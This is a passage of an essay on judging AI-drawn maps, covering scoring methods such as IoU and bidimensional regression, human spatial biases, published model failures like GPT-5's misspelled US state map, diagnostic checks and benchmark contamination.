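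The smooth shapes are good evidence against a plain lookup table, but the coordinate tables may still have been important, because a model could have learned smooth continents from them. Since everything a text-only model knows about the Earth's geography has to come from its training text somehow, a map of the real Earth can't show whether the model can also work out a layout that was never in that text.

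### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the land-or-water experiment, or of the GPT-4V outlines, with the leading models of 2026. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a pair of posts by Tom Pepinsky, who teaches Southeast Asian politics and wanted a map of the region's language families. In *Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, Pepinsky (2025) asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high for the map. The model used national borders as the borders between languages, grouped Laos with northern Borneo, and gave the legend colours that did not match the map.

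Ten months later Pepinsky tried again with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as he describes in *AI Generated Maps of Southeast Asia Are Here* (2026). This time the final map was good enough to use in his teaching, with legible labels and fairly precise language areas, but the first attempts contained major errors. He had to explain, among other things, that Assamese does not extend into Myanmar, and he supplied maps of two language families and lists of ethnic groups and their locations. The process took about 24 hours, partly because of limits on how many messages he could send, compared with about half an hour of prompting for his best result in 2025.

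The newer model may well be much better at drawing maps, but we can't tell how much better from the two attempts, because the second had far more time and help. Pepinsky's result is encouraging evidence that an expert can now get a useful map from a model. It is a poor test of the model's memory, since he supplied much of the correct information.

The format of a map also matters a lot when models don't have to rely on memory. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (2026) gave models city maps both as images and as GeoJSON, a text format that lists the coordinates of shapes. GPT-6 Astra answered 96 per cent of the open-ended questions correctly from the text and 61 per cent from the images. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, answered 90 per cent correctly from the text and 51 per cent from the images. Testing Astra only on images would therefore have made it look much weaker than Kimi K3 tested on text.

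The harness can make an even bigger difference. *Plan2Map* (2026) tested how well AI systems could reconstruct boundaries from planning documents. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, writing the coordinates directly, averaged an overlap of 0.108 with the true areas, where 1 is a perfect match. GeoPlanAgent, a system built for the task, averaged 0.736. Someone who saw only the direct attempts could easily have concluded that current AI couldn't do the task.

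### Trying a second route

A model that fails to map a place by one method may succeed by another, so a judge should try at least two before saying that it can't. It helps if the methods have little in common, since two pictures from the same image generator will probably share its weaknesses even if the prompts are very different. Coordinates and drawing code make a practical pair for most people, because both take only a few minutes and neither involves an image generator. Someone who can write a short script and pay for thousands of questions could add the point-by-point method.

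Success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model with no tools can list the capitals of Africa with the right locations, it must contain that information, even if its SVG drawing is bad. If the list is bad too, the case against the model is stronger, though a third route might still succeed. For a claim about a finished product, the judge should leave the tools on and try the routes a customer would use.

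More attempts also mean more chances to get lucky. If a tester tries ten prompts and publishes only the best or worst map, readers get a wrong idea of how well the model usually does. Testers can avoid this by fixing the methods and the number of attempts in advance and reporting every result. For example, they could ask for three lists of coordinates and three SVG files, all with web search off.

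## Scoring a map

Most people would judge a model's maps by eye, which is enough to catch an error like Nairobi in the sea but is a poor way to decide which of two bad maps is worse. A map can also be good in one respect and very bad in another, so it helps to score four things separately: how much the drawn areas overlap the real ones, how well places keep their relative positions, whether the right regions touch, and whether the labels are correct.

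### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of points a model gets right, can make a land-or-water map look better than it is, because about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface is water. A program that always answers "water" scores about 71 per cent without using any geographical information, so a model that scores 75 per cent has done hardly any better.

Another problem is that the points on a grid like henry's crowd together towards the poles. The region south of 70° south covers 3 per cent of the globe but gets 11 per cent of the points. Most of it is Antarctica, so a model can pick up a lot of marks by answering "land" there. The remedy is to weight each point by the cosine of its latitude:

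weighted accuracy = sum of cos(latitude) over the correct points ÷ sum of cos(latitude) over all points

A point on the equator then counts as 1, a point at 60° as 0.5 and a point at the pole as 0. This corrects for the grid, but answering "water" every time still scores about 71 per cent.

### Overlap

A better score for areas is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area inside both the drawn and the real shape ÷ area inside at least one of them

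IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For land, the program that always answers "water" gets 0, and one that always answers "land" gets 0.29. Suppose a model correctly marks 20 per cent of the globe as land, misses the other 9 per cent that is land, and marks as land another 5 per cent that is really sea. Its accuracy is 86 per cent, but its IoU is 20 ÷ 34, or 0.59.

*OVerSeeC* (2026), which describes a system that turns satellite images into route-planning maps, reports a separate IoU for each class of ground. A tester should likewise report one for each country on a political map, because in a combined score a large country such as Algeria would far outweigh a small one such as Rwanda.

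The same distance error lowers IoU more for a small country than for a large one. The lowest average error that Decoupes and Guille found for French cities was 87 km. If a model draws a square country 1,000 km wide and puts it 87 km too far east, the IoU is 0.84. For a square country 160 km wide, about the size of Rwanda, the same mistake gives 0.30. If the drawn country doesn't overlap the real one at all, the score is 0, whether the drawing is in the country next door or on another continent.

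Adding a distance helps with this. *OVerSeeC* compares its planned routes with routes drawn by people. It measures the distance from each point on a planned route to the nearest point on any of the people's routes, averages these distances and divides the average by the map's diagonal. A tester could compare coastlines the same way, but would have to measure in both directions. If we measure only from the drawn coast to the real one, a model that accurately draws one stretch of Portugal's coast and leaves out the rest of Europe gets a perfect score.

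### Position

The usual way to score the placement of towns and other points is bidimensional regression. Carbon's *BiDimRegression* traces the method to Tobler's work in geography in 1965. It moves, turns and resizes the true map as a whole to fit the drawn one as closely as possible, then measures how well they match. Differences in overall position, angle and size don't affect the score, because someone sketching a map on a blank page has no reason to use any particular scale.

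The calculation is short if we write each town as a complex number. A town 2 km east and 1.5 km north of the centre of the map is 2 + 1.5i. Let z be a town's true position and w its drawn position, each measured from the average position of the towns on its own map. Then:

r = |sum of conj(z)w| ÷ √(sum of |z|² × sum of |w|²)

Here conj(z) is z with the sign of its i part reversed, and |z| is the town's distance from the centre. An r of 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means none.

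If four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 km wide and 3 km high, each is 2.5 km from the centre, so |z|² is 6.25 for each town and adds up to 25. If a model draws the rectangle at twice the size and in a corner of the page, every w is 2z once we centre the drawing. The top of the fraction is then 50 and the bottom is √(25 × 100) = 50, so r = 1.

Now suppose the model draws the rectangle perfectly but swaps the names of two opposite corners. The two correct towns each add 6.25 to the sum. Each swapped town is at −z, so it subtracts 6.25. The sum is therefore zero and r = 0, even though the outline is correct.

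The table also shows what happens if the model swaps two towns on the same side. For the column on neighbours, the rectangle is divided into four equal districts, one around each town, and two districts are neighbours if they share an edge.

| Drawing | Overlap of the outline, after resizing | Position (r) | Correct neighbours | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at twice the size, shifted | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
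| Two towns swapped on a short side | 1 | 0.64 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Two towns swapped on a long side | 1 | 0.36 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Two opposite towns swapped | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Swapping opposite towns gives the worst position score but leaves every district with the right neighbours. A single total would hide this difference, especially on a larger map. If a model swaps two typical towns out of 50, r falls only to about 0.96, which a reader might mistake for slightly sloppy drawing. It is better to score shape and labels separately. The tester can keep north at the top, match the dots to the true positions without looking at the names, work out r, and only then check the names.

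### Mirror images, chance and missing towns

Some versions of the method also allow mirroring the map to improve the fit. With the opposite towns swapped, this raises r from 0 to 0.96, because the mirrored rectangle has all four towns close to where the model put them. A tester marking real maps should forbid mirroring, since it would put Somalia on Africa's Atlantic coast.

Whether scoring should ignore rotation depends on the prompt. *MindCube* (2025), a test in which models work out the layout of a scene from a few views, does not specify the layout's orientation, so its scoring tries several rotations first. If the prompt asks for a map with north at the top, a large rotation is an error. The prompt also determines whether to ignore shifts in position and changes in size. If the tester asked for latitudes and longitudes and every city came out 500 km too far west, r could still be nearly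 1, so the tester should also report the average error in kilometres.

A low r may also be no better than chance. Thrash, Giannopoulos and Schinazi (2014), in *Bidimensional regression*, compared pairs of maps made of random points. The square of r averaged about 0.10 with 10 points and 0.03 with 40. Randomly shuffling the labels on a map of n towns gives an average squared r of exactly 1 ÷ (n − 1), which is a third for the four corners of the rectangle. Four towns are therefore far too few to test a model, though they are enough to show how the formula works.

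Models and people often leave places out. A tester should leave these gaps empty and report how many places are missing, because otherwise a model could raise its score by omitting every town it was likely to misplace. Filling the gaps with the positions that fit best can also inflate the score. When Thrash and colleagues did this for 4 out of 10 of their random points, the average r² rose from 0.09 to 0.37, though the two maps were still unrelated. With data from real people who had each placed eight landmarks, filling in one made no clear difference, but filling in two or three did.

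### Neighbours

An adjacency score checks which regions touch. The tester lists the borders on the drawn map and the borders on the real one, then calculates:

precision = correct borders drawn ÷ all borders drawn

recall = correct borders drawn ÷ all real borders

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kenya borders Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. If a model's map leaves out the border with South Sudan and adds borders with Rwanda and Burundi, four of its six borders are right, so precision is 0.67. The map has four of Kenya's five real borders, so recall is 0.80. F1 is 0.73.

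*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) argues against relying on F1 alone to score the network of places a model builds from a description. The paper separately counts missing places, invented places, invented links and reversed relations, such as north given as south. A model that remembers every place but connects them wrongly has a different problem from one that forgets half of them, even if their F1 scores are the same.

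This score needs a rule for small gaps. Hand-drawn borders rarely meet exactly, and if the tester requires them to, a very good map could show no neighbouring countries. It is also better to take the borders from the drawing than to ask the model for them, because a model may be able to list Kenya's neighbours from memory and still draw them in the wrong places.

Adjacency doesn't measure shape or direction. If a model draws Portugal east of Spain, the two countries still touch, so the border counts as correct. *MindCube* scores direction by taking pairs of objects that appear on both maps and checking whether one lies in the right direction from the other, which would detect the error with Portugal.

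### Labels

The simplest label score is the share of places with the right name in the right spot, but the tester still has to decide how to treat misspellings. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) had five models list the landmarks on 32 hand-drawn maps and scored the names by F1. Models from the Qwen3-VL family scored 0.88 to 0.90, and two Gemma3 models about 0.82. Some of the Gemma3 errors were small, such as "picker fence" for "picket fence", but the smaller Gemma3 model also turned "site of forest fire" into "pits of forest fire". These models were reading maps, but the same kinds of error appear when models draw them. It makes sense to count spelling and placement errors separately, because a misspelt capital in the right place is a much smaller fault than a correctly spelt one in the wrong country.

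People often share a map because of one absurd label, but we should expect such labels even from a model that is usually right. If a map has 50 labels and each independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, the whole map will be right only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To draw a perfect map nine times out of ten, the model would need to get each label right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

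Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. If the errors were always swaps within 25 fixed pairs of neighbours, and the model swapped each pair 2 per cent of the time, each label would still be right 98 per cent of the time. But the whole map would be right about 60 per cent of the time, because the mistakes would come in pairs. A tester should therefore report both the share of correct labels and the share of perfect maps. The share of correct labels is a better measure of what the model knows, but the share of perfect maps matters more to someone who wants to print the map without checking it.

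### The mistakes people make

We need a standard to judge whether any of these scores is good. If the standard is human ability, we need to know how people score, and people's mental maps contain some predictable errors.

The best-known example comes from *Distortions in judged spatial relations* (Stevens and Coupe, 1978), in which people in San Diego, California, drew a line showing the direction of Reno, Nevada. Most pointed north-east. Reno is north-west of San Diego, because the coast of California slants far to the east as it runs south. Stevens and Coupe suggested that people store locations in a hierarchy. On this account, they remember that Nevada is east of California and that Reno is in Nevada, and infer that Reno is east of San Diego because they have never stored the direction between the two cities.

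People also remember places as more neatly aligned than they are. They tend to say that Berkeley is north-east of Stanford, though it is north-west, apparently because they remember the slanting San Francisco Bay as running north to south. They also line Europe up with the United States, so they place Rome south of Philadelphia, though it is about two degrees further north. Tversky (1981), in *Distortions in memory for maps*, attributes such errors to normal mental processing rather than to a failure of it. Nobody concludes from the Reno error that people lack general intelligence, so the same error is weak evidence that a machine lacks it.

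### The same questions put to models

Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, tested whether models make these mistakes too. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times each, and told them to reply with only the direction. The possible answers were north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. For seven pairs, the positions of the states, countries or continents suggested the wrong answer.

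All three models got at least 85 per cent on the ordinary questions. On the misleading ones, GPT-4 got 33 per cent, GPT-3.5 got 16 per cent and Llama-2 got 7 per cent. The last two scores are worse than guessing, so something was biasing those two models towards the wrong answer.

There is a problem with the answer key, though. It takes Toronto to be south-east of Portland, Oregon, because Toronto has the lower latitude. But the shortest route over the globe sets off slightly north of east, and on that reading the models' usual answer, north-east, is correct. The same goes for the questions about Monaco and Chicago and about Rome and Philadelphia. No model got a single mark on any of the three. The other four misleading questions don't have this ambiguity:

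| From | To | Correct direction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Reno | North-west | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wilmington, Delaware | Philadelphia | North-east | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Memphis | Milwaukee | North-east | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tijuana | San Antonio | South-east | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4 gets 58 per cent on these four questions, still well below its 86 per cent on the ordinary ones. But four questions are very few, and asking each one ten times adds little when the model usually gets a question right every time or wrong every time. The models do seem to make human-like errors, though not the same ones. GPT-4 made such an error on the Reno question, while the older GPT-3.5 mostly got it right.

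Fulman and colleagues also found that the models could give accurate coordinates for the cities but did not seem to use them when answering questions about direction. A map plotted from GPT-4's coordinates might therefore have put Reno in the right place, even though GPT-4 usually gave the wrong direction.

Truong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, a 22-question version of the test with and without the coordinates. Supplying the coordinates raised its score from 41 to 64 per cent. It got all ten questions about states and countries right, up from seven, and all four about lining up continents, up from two. With or without the coordinates, it got none of the four questions like the one about Berkeley and Stanford right, and none of another four in which nearness caused the bias.

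Truong and colleagues attribute those zeros to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. They may be right, but in their tests GPT-4.1 scored 97.5 per cent at calculating the bearing between two pairs of coordinates, which is nearly the same task. It scored 47.5 per cent at naming the direction. One example for that task gives "West" as the right answer for a point that lies to the south-east. If other answers in the key are also wrong, some of the model's apparent failures may be correct answers.

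These studies show what kinds of mistakes people and models make, but not how well an ordinary adult would draw a map of Africa. To find out, a judge would have to give people the same prompt, with no atlas, and mark their maps the same way as the model's. The choice of people also matters. "Levels of AGI" compares AI systems with skilled adults, which for this task might mean people who have studied geography. A model could well beat a random group of adults but lose to a group of geography teachers.

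## Finding out why a map is wrong and what the error proves

A score measures how bad a map is but doesn't explain why. A wrong label on Oregon shows a gap in the language model's knowledge of geography only if the error came from the language model, not the image generator. People who publish failed maps as evidence about general intelligence rarely find out which of the two caused the error.

### The best-known failures

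OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day The Register, a technology news site, published the result of asking GPT-5 to "generate a map of the USA with each state named". *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reports that the sizes and shapes of the states were right, but every name was wrong except Montana and Kansas. Oregon was "Onegon", Oklahoma was "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota was "Ternia". Language Log tried the same prompt and got more correct names, though North Dakota was now "MOROTA" and West Virginia "NESK AMENSI". GPT-5 made no mistakes when asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas.

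A few months earlier, Gary Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a map of the US states that have major ports and above-average income. *ChatGPT Blows Mapmaking 101* describes the five different maps he ended up with, none of them quite right. The first highlighted Illinois, which was not in the data table ChatGPT had just shown him. Florida disappeared from the second. A later map left out the whole west coast, and another included Vermont, which has no sea coast. ChatGPT said it had made one of the changes by applying stricter income criteria.

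In 2025, Pepinsky asked o4-mini-high for maps of Southeast Asia, and the maps contradicted the text that came with them. Below the first map, the model described where people speak each language family, and Pepinsky thought the description deserved an A-minus. When he asked for improvements, the maps got worse. One had a city called "Hnnooi" and put Jakarta in Malaysia. Another still used national borders after he had told the model not to.

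In July 2026, a US State Department official showed a mislabelled map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, with African officials in the audience. The six countries named on the slide were Nigeria, Mozambique, Uganda, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Cameroon, according to Citizen Digital's *US State Department regrets "unfortunate error" after map mislabels every African country* (2026). Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) reports that the map put Nigeria in the Sahara, Mozambique in the Horn of Africa and Côte d'Ivoire on the wrong side of the continent. Reuters also found a watermark indicating that the image came from OpenAI's tools. The department took responsibility and said a member of staff had changed the slides in a hurry.

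*The US State Department Redraws the Map of Africa* (Bass, 2026) published the slide first and described it in more detail. Uganda and Malawi were in roughly the right area but had the wrong borders, and the line from Cameroon's name didn't reach any country. A commenter on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared the coloured areas with an atlas and concluded that they were drainage basins. The area marked as Uganda contained Lake Victoria, and the one marked as Nigeria roughly matched the land that drains into Lake Chad. If so, the map showed the real boundaries of drainage basins rather than countries.

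These cases don't show how often AI systems draw bad maps, because people share the funny ones. Brilliant Maps' *23 Examples Of AI Being Dumb When It Comes To Making Maps* (2025) took most of its examples from a social media account that collects AI failures.

### The image generators of late 2026

OpenAI has since replaced the image generator in ChatGPT several times. For the April 2026 version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI promised better typography, web access and a "thinking" mode, according to Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026). Willison's *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman compared the improvement from OpenAI's first "gpt-image" model to the second with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Images 2.5 followed on 8 September. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found it better at keeping people and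 pets recognisable. Images 2.5 also lets users mark the part of a picture they want to change.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of these generators on the map prompts above. index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with thinking mode* reports that Images 2.0 and Google's Nano Banana 2 both accurately mapped the Aztec, Maya and Inca empires. That is encouraging, but a single map, good or bad, doesn't show how a generator usually performs.

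The closest thing to a proper test uses infographics. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image generators on 600 prompts for 30 types of chart and diagram. None of the types was a map, but an infographic, like a map, has to combine shapes, names and data correctly. The researchers wrote about nine yes-or-no questions to check each picture, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

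| Image generator | Checks passed | Pictures that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 55% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 39% | 7% |

The prompts contained all the data, so the generators can't have failed because they lacked facts. On average they passed 66 per cent of the checks on decoration but only 21 per cent of the checks that all the data was there. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-Image-1.5 with a prompt for a whole newspaper page in which every word and number had to stay the same, but a company's chosen example is evidently a poor guide to how often its product gets everything right.

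Tang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and those available in late 2026 may be much better. Bad AI-made pictures still appear in public. In November 2026, customers at a McDonald's in Blackburn, England, noticed that an AI-made mural of their town included Liverpool's Metropolitan Cathedral and the word "crampions", according to NDTV's *McDonald's Faces Backlash Over AI-Generated Mural With Landmark Mistakes, Spelling Blunders* (2026). But the staff who designed the mural could have used an old generator, and so could whoever made the State Department's slide.

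### How an image generator writes a word

Many image generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove it in steps, each time moving towards a picture that fits the prompt. Others predict image tokens, which represent small patches of the picture, one after another, much as a language model predicts text.

Neither kind normally takes letters from a font, as a word processor does, so both have to draw the word "Oregon" the same way they draw the coast of Oregon. Letters leave much less room for error. Nobody will notice if the coast is a few pixels off, but one extra stroke can turn the "r" into an "n" and make the label read "Onegon".

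The generator may also have little information about spelling. In many systems, a network called a text encoder first turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. The encoder often treats a common word as a single token, so its numbers may represent what Oregon is without recording which letters are in the name. The generator then has to learn the spelling from training pictures that contain the word. The prompt that The Register used didn't include the fifty state names, so either the language model had to write them into its instructions or the image generator had to supply them.

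Outlines are probably easier than labels because they vary less from map to map. Texas has the same shape on thousands of maps, while its label varies in size, position, font and language, and is sometimes just "TX". A generator that has learned what a labelled map looks like could therefore draw good borders and fill them with shapes that resemble words. Trainers who use the US map as a demonstration regularly see this pattern. In AI for Education's *AI Hallucinations in Practice*, the state boundaries are usually good, but Mississippi becomes "Maisisipor". Maps without labels can be impressive. East of Nowhere's *OpenAI can now make accurate maps sort of* shows a relief map of New York State by GPT-4o with the Adirondacks, the Finger Lakes and the Hudson River in the right places, though the details are sloppy up close.

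Labels can also end up in the wrong place. Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025) includes a picture of a possum with the nose label pointing to a leg and the tail label to a foot. The country names on the State Department's map were also readable but misplaced.

### Why the text can be right when the picture is wrong

A system can state the right answer in text and draw the wrong one because the text and the picture often come from different parts of the system. *GIR-Bench* (2025), which tested models that both interpret and generate images, found that they often had the knowledge a picture needed but didn't use it when drawing. In many of these systems, a capable language model passes its output to a separate image generator through a connection that carries little information. Even if the language model works out the right answer, the generator may not receive it,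 or may not follow it because it was trained to make pictures look good.

This is a bigger problem for maps than for most pictures. A paragraph of instructions is enough to describe a cat on a sofa, but not the borders of fifty states. The language model could send coordinates instead, but the generator may not be able to use them. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested six image generators on street scenes from particular city blocks. Adding the names of streets and neighbourhoods made the pictures more like the real places, while adding coordinates helped only a little, and not consistently. The result may not hold for maps, but it is a reason not to assume that an image generator can plot a point from its coordinates.

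A model can also be worse at describing an image than at reproducing it. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that one model reproduced film posters well but made more than seven times as many factual errors when describing them in words. So a bad answer in text doesn't prove that a system has no record of what a place looks like.

### Five checks

To find out why a map is wrong, a tester can run five checks. For GPT-5's map of the United States, they would be:

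1. Ask for the facts as text, with web search and other tools off. Include separate facts, such as the coordinates of each state capital, and relations that follow from them, such as which of two capitals is further west.
2. Ask for the same map without labels.
3. Supply a file of real state boundaries and ask for a program that uses it to draw and label the map.
4. Upload the finished picture in a new conversation and ask for a list of its errors. Do the same with a correct map.
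5. Repeat the original prompt ten times, each time in a new conversation.

The third check leaves out the image generator. Pepinsky tried something similar at the end of his 2025 post, when he had another OpenAI model, o3, make a map from real language data. This map was far better than the pictures, but he had to find some of the files himself and correct several mistakes. It still left out the Karenic languages on the border between Thailand and Myanmar.

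The fourth check includes a correct map because a model that has to list errors may invent some. Models also differ a lot in how well they check pictures. In the infographic test, Tang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with people's, but GPT-5-mini's had a correlation of only 0.70. Even Gemini disagreed with people on 12 per cent of the questions about whether sizes and positions matched the data, mostly because it missed errors.

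Ten repeats are enough to see whether the same errors come back, but they don't show that a system is reliable. A system that gets a quarter of its maps wrong would still draw ten correct ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

| Result of the checks | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The facts are wrong in text and in pictures, but the map from real data is right | Missing or false knowledge |
| The coordinates are right, but answers about direction or neighbours are wrong | Spatial reasoning |
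| The text and the program are right, but the pictures have different errors each time | Rendering |
| The pictures and the program both ignore the same part of the prompt | Following instructions |
| The system finds the errors when asked, but gave no warning about them | Not checking its work |
| The system can't find the errors even when asked | Inability to check pictures |

A system can have several of these faults at once. GPT-5's US map was mainly a rendering failure, since its written list of states and capitals was perfect, the shapes were right and the misspellings changed when Language Log repeated the prompt. GPT-5 also delivered the map without correcting it. The list doesn't show whether the language model knew where the states were, but the label "SOLTH CARRUNA" was where South Carolina should be, which suggests that at least some names were matched to the right places.

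Marcus's maps are harder to explain. One error must have arisen between the table and the map, because Illinois was on the map but not in the table. A reader of Marcus's newsletter asked whether ChatGPT would have done better if asked only for a list of the states. Without such a list, we can't tell whether ChatGPT kept choosing different states or kept colouring the wrong ones. The request was also vague. "Average income" could mean the mean or the median, and a port on the Great Lakes might or might not count. That could lead two careful people to draw different maps, but it wouldn't lead one of them to draw five different maps, as ChatGPT did.

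Pepinsky suspected that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. Its training data may include many statements that most people in Vietnam speak an Austroasiatic language, but those aren't enough to draw the boundary of the language family. To test this, he asked for a language map of Europe, which people have written about and mapped far more. Paris was in the right place, but the map got worse towards the edges of the continent and the colours made no sense. Missing knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. It is also an unlikely reason for misplacing Hanoi, since many texts give the city's location.

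Nobody can tell from the published reports why the State Department's map is wrong, because they don't give the prompt, the software version or the number of attempts. A staff member might have supplied the map of drainage basins, though Language Log assumed that OpenAI's software had chosen it.

### The argument from an easy failure

People who post such maps often have an argument like this in mind:

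1. Any generally intelligent system could draw a correct, labelled map of the United States.
2. GPT-5 cannot draw one.
3. Therefore, GPT-5 is not generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is too strong, because plenty of people couldn't draw that map, and most definitions of AGI allow a system to fail at some things. A reader of Language Log asked how a typical student would do at drawing a figure with labelled body parts. Mark Liberman, who runs the blog, expected a very bad drawing with correct labels, the opposite of what GPT-5 produced. A critic could therefore revise the premise to say that any generally intelligent system that can list the states and draw their shapes could also put the right names on them. This version is harder to reject, because the system needs no more knowledge or artistic skill and only has to combine two things it can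 already do.

The Register's map doesn't prove premise 2, because failing once doesn't mean that GPT-5 can't succeed. Language Log's second attempt was better, and a program using real boundary data might have worked the first time. "GPT-5" is also ambiguous. Premise 2 may well be true of map pictures if "GPT-5" means ChatGPT with its 2025 image generator, but if it means the language model, premise 2 needs evidence that the language model was at fault. It is easy to prove premise 2 about the whole product and then mistakenly apply the conclusion to the language model alone.

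A critic can still argue that a bad map is evidence against general intelligence, even if it isn't proof. Whether that is true depends on what made the map bad. If an image generator garbles nearly every label regardless of its instructions, a brilliant language model and a poor one would produce equally bad maps with it, so a bad map wouldn't help us tell which one we had. The evidence would be much stronger if the system still failed to combine facts when ordinary software did the drawing.

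### Competence and performance

The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone made a general version of this point in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from psychology and linguistics. Competence is what a system knows or has the underlying ability to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can produce an ungrammatical sentence and still know the grammar. Firestone argues that we should try to put people and machines under similar constraints before we attribute a difference in performance to a difference in competence.

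We could ask a geography teacher to make the US map by typing a prompt into the same image generator. She would get something like "Onegon" too, and nobody would conclude that she didn't know the state's name. We could also bypass the image generator by asking GPT-5 for names and coordinates and having ordinary software print them. Liberman tried a version of this with body parts by uploading a picture for GPT-5 to label. He thought it did acceptably, although a reader pointed out that it had labelled an empty spot as a hand. One picture is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of the difficulty lay in labelling pictures GPT-5 had drawn itself.

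The distinction between lacking a competence and failing to show it can easily become an excuse, because a defender could say after every failure that the competence was there but hidden. That claim is convincing only if the competence can be demonstrated in some other way. GPT-5's written list demonstrates that it knew the names of the states, but there is no comparable evidence that ChatGPT had a stable and correct answer to Marcus's question. Success calls for the same caution, because a system can produce a correct map by plotting a downloaded file of borders without knowing where the borders are.

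### Failing to notice

Unlike GPT-5, the geography teacher would notice "Onegon" and throw the map away. Even if the image generator caused every error, a product that provides such a map without comment lacks something we expect from an intelligent person.

These systems can sometimes identify their mistakes, though, even when they fail to correct them. Language Log also asked GPT-5 for a timeline of US presidents and got a picture with invented names, including "EDWARD WIERDL". GPT-5 then acknowledged that some of the names were wrong and offered to try again, but eight attempts didn't produce a correct timeline. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) describes a similar exchange about a full coffee cup with holes in it. After a complaint, the model explained that the coffee would leak and proposed a cup with a solid inner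 lining, but it then drew much the same cup without the lining.

In Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics*, GPT-5 responded to complaints about garbled book titles by explaining that image generation often produces such errors and suggesting less text. The advice was sensible, but a user needed it before seeing the pictures. These systems lacked the judgement to stop using a tool that kept failing, even though GPT-5 could have written out the list of presidents as text in a few seconds.

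Failing to notice errors is strong evidence against general intelligence as OpenAI's charter defines it, because the charter requires autonomy. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so we might ask why eight attempts brought no reliable improvement. Learning wouldn't have helped, though, if the image generator couldn't draw the letters.

People miss such errors too. According to Health Policy Watch's *US Government Burns Goodwill With Incorrect Map of Africa*, the official who presented the State Department's slide didn't notice anything wrong. The same article puts Mozambique on the west coast of southern Africa, when it is on the east coast. In January 2026 a local office of the US National Weather Service published a wind forecast for the Idaho towns of "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod", which don't exist. Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that the office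 had used AI to make the base map. VICE's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Hallucinated Fake Towns in Idaho* then said that "Ohio residents" had never heard of the towns, although the forecast was for Idaho.

We don't doubt these people's general intelligence, because we assume they would have spotted the errors if they had looked properly. A model that lists the errors in its own map when asked deserves some of the same credit. Its developers could change the harness so that the model inspects every picture before the user sees it. The product would then make better maps, even though the language model would be the same.

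### When a test becomes famous

The US map prompt became popular almost immediately, and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT is still a bullshit machine* reported on it around the time GPT-5 came out. Developers also see posts about the prompt and can train a model to do better on it, so a correct US map from a later model is weaker evidence than it would have been in August 2025.

The trainers at AI for Education have had to keep changing their demonstration of AI errors as models improved. They started with acrostic poems, moved on to counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and then used the map of US states and capitals. But a trainer can't tell from one demonstration whether a model has improved in general or only at that task.

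Tang and colleagues tested for this problem by running the ten generators on 100 infographics published after the generators were released. Most did about as well as before. GPT-Image-1.5 passed only 29 per cent of the checks, down from 52 per cent, which may mean that some of the original infographics were in its training data. The new infographics could also have been harder for that generator in particular, but the drop is large enough to justify caution.

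A tester can run the famous US map prompt alongside similar ones that nobody has posted about, such as the provinces of Argentina or the counties of Hungary. If only the US map is good, the model may have been specially trained on it, or may just have seen more maps of the United States. If all the maps are good, the improvement is probably broader.

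## Testing layouts the model has not memorised

A language model that draws a good map of Argentina's provinces may only be recalling coordinates from its training data. Few people have posted about maps of these provinces, but plenty of text describes where they are. Recall is even more likely to explain a good map of the world.

If a tester invents a building and describes it in the prompt, the model has to work out the layout from the description rather than recall it. People do this with what psychologists call a cognitive map, an internal representation of a layout that lets them plan new routes and judge distances and directions. Someone who has memorised only a list of turns can repeat the route, but can't point to where they started or find a quicker way back.

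### Six rooms

A tester could give a model this description, with all tools off:

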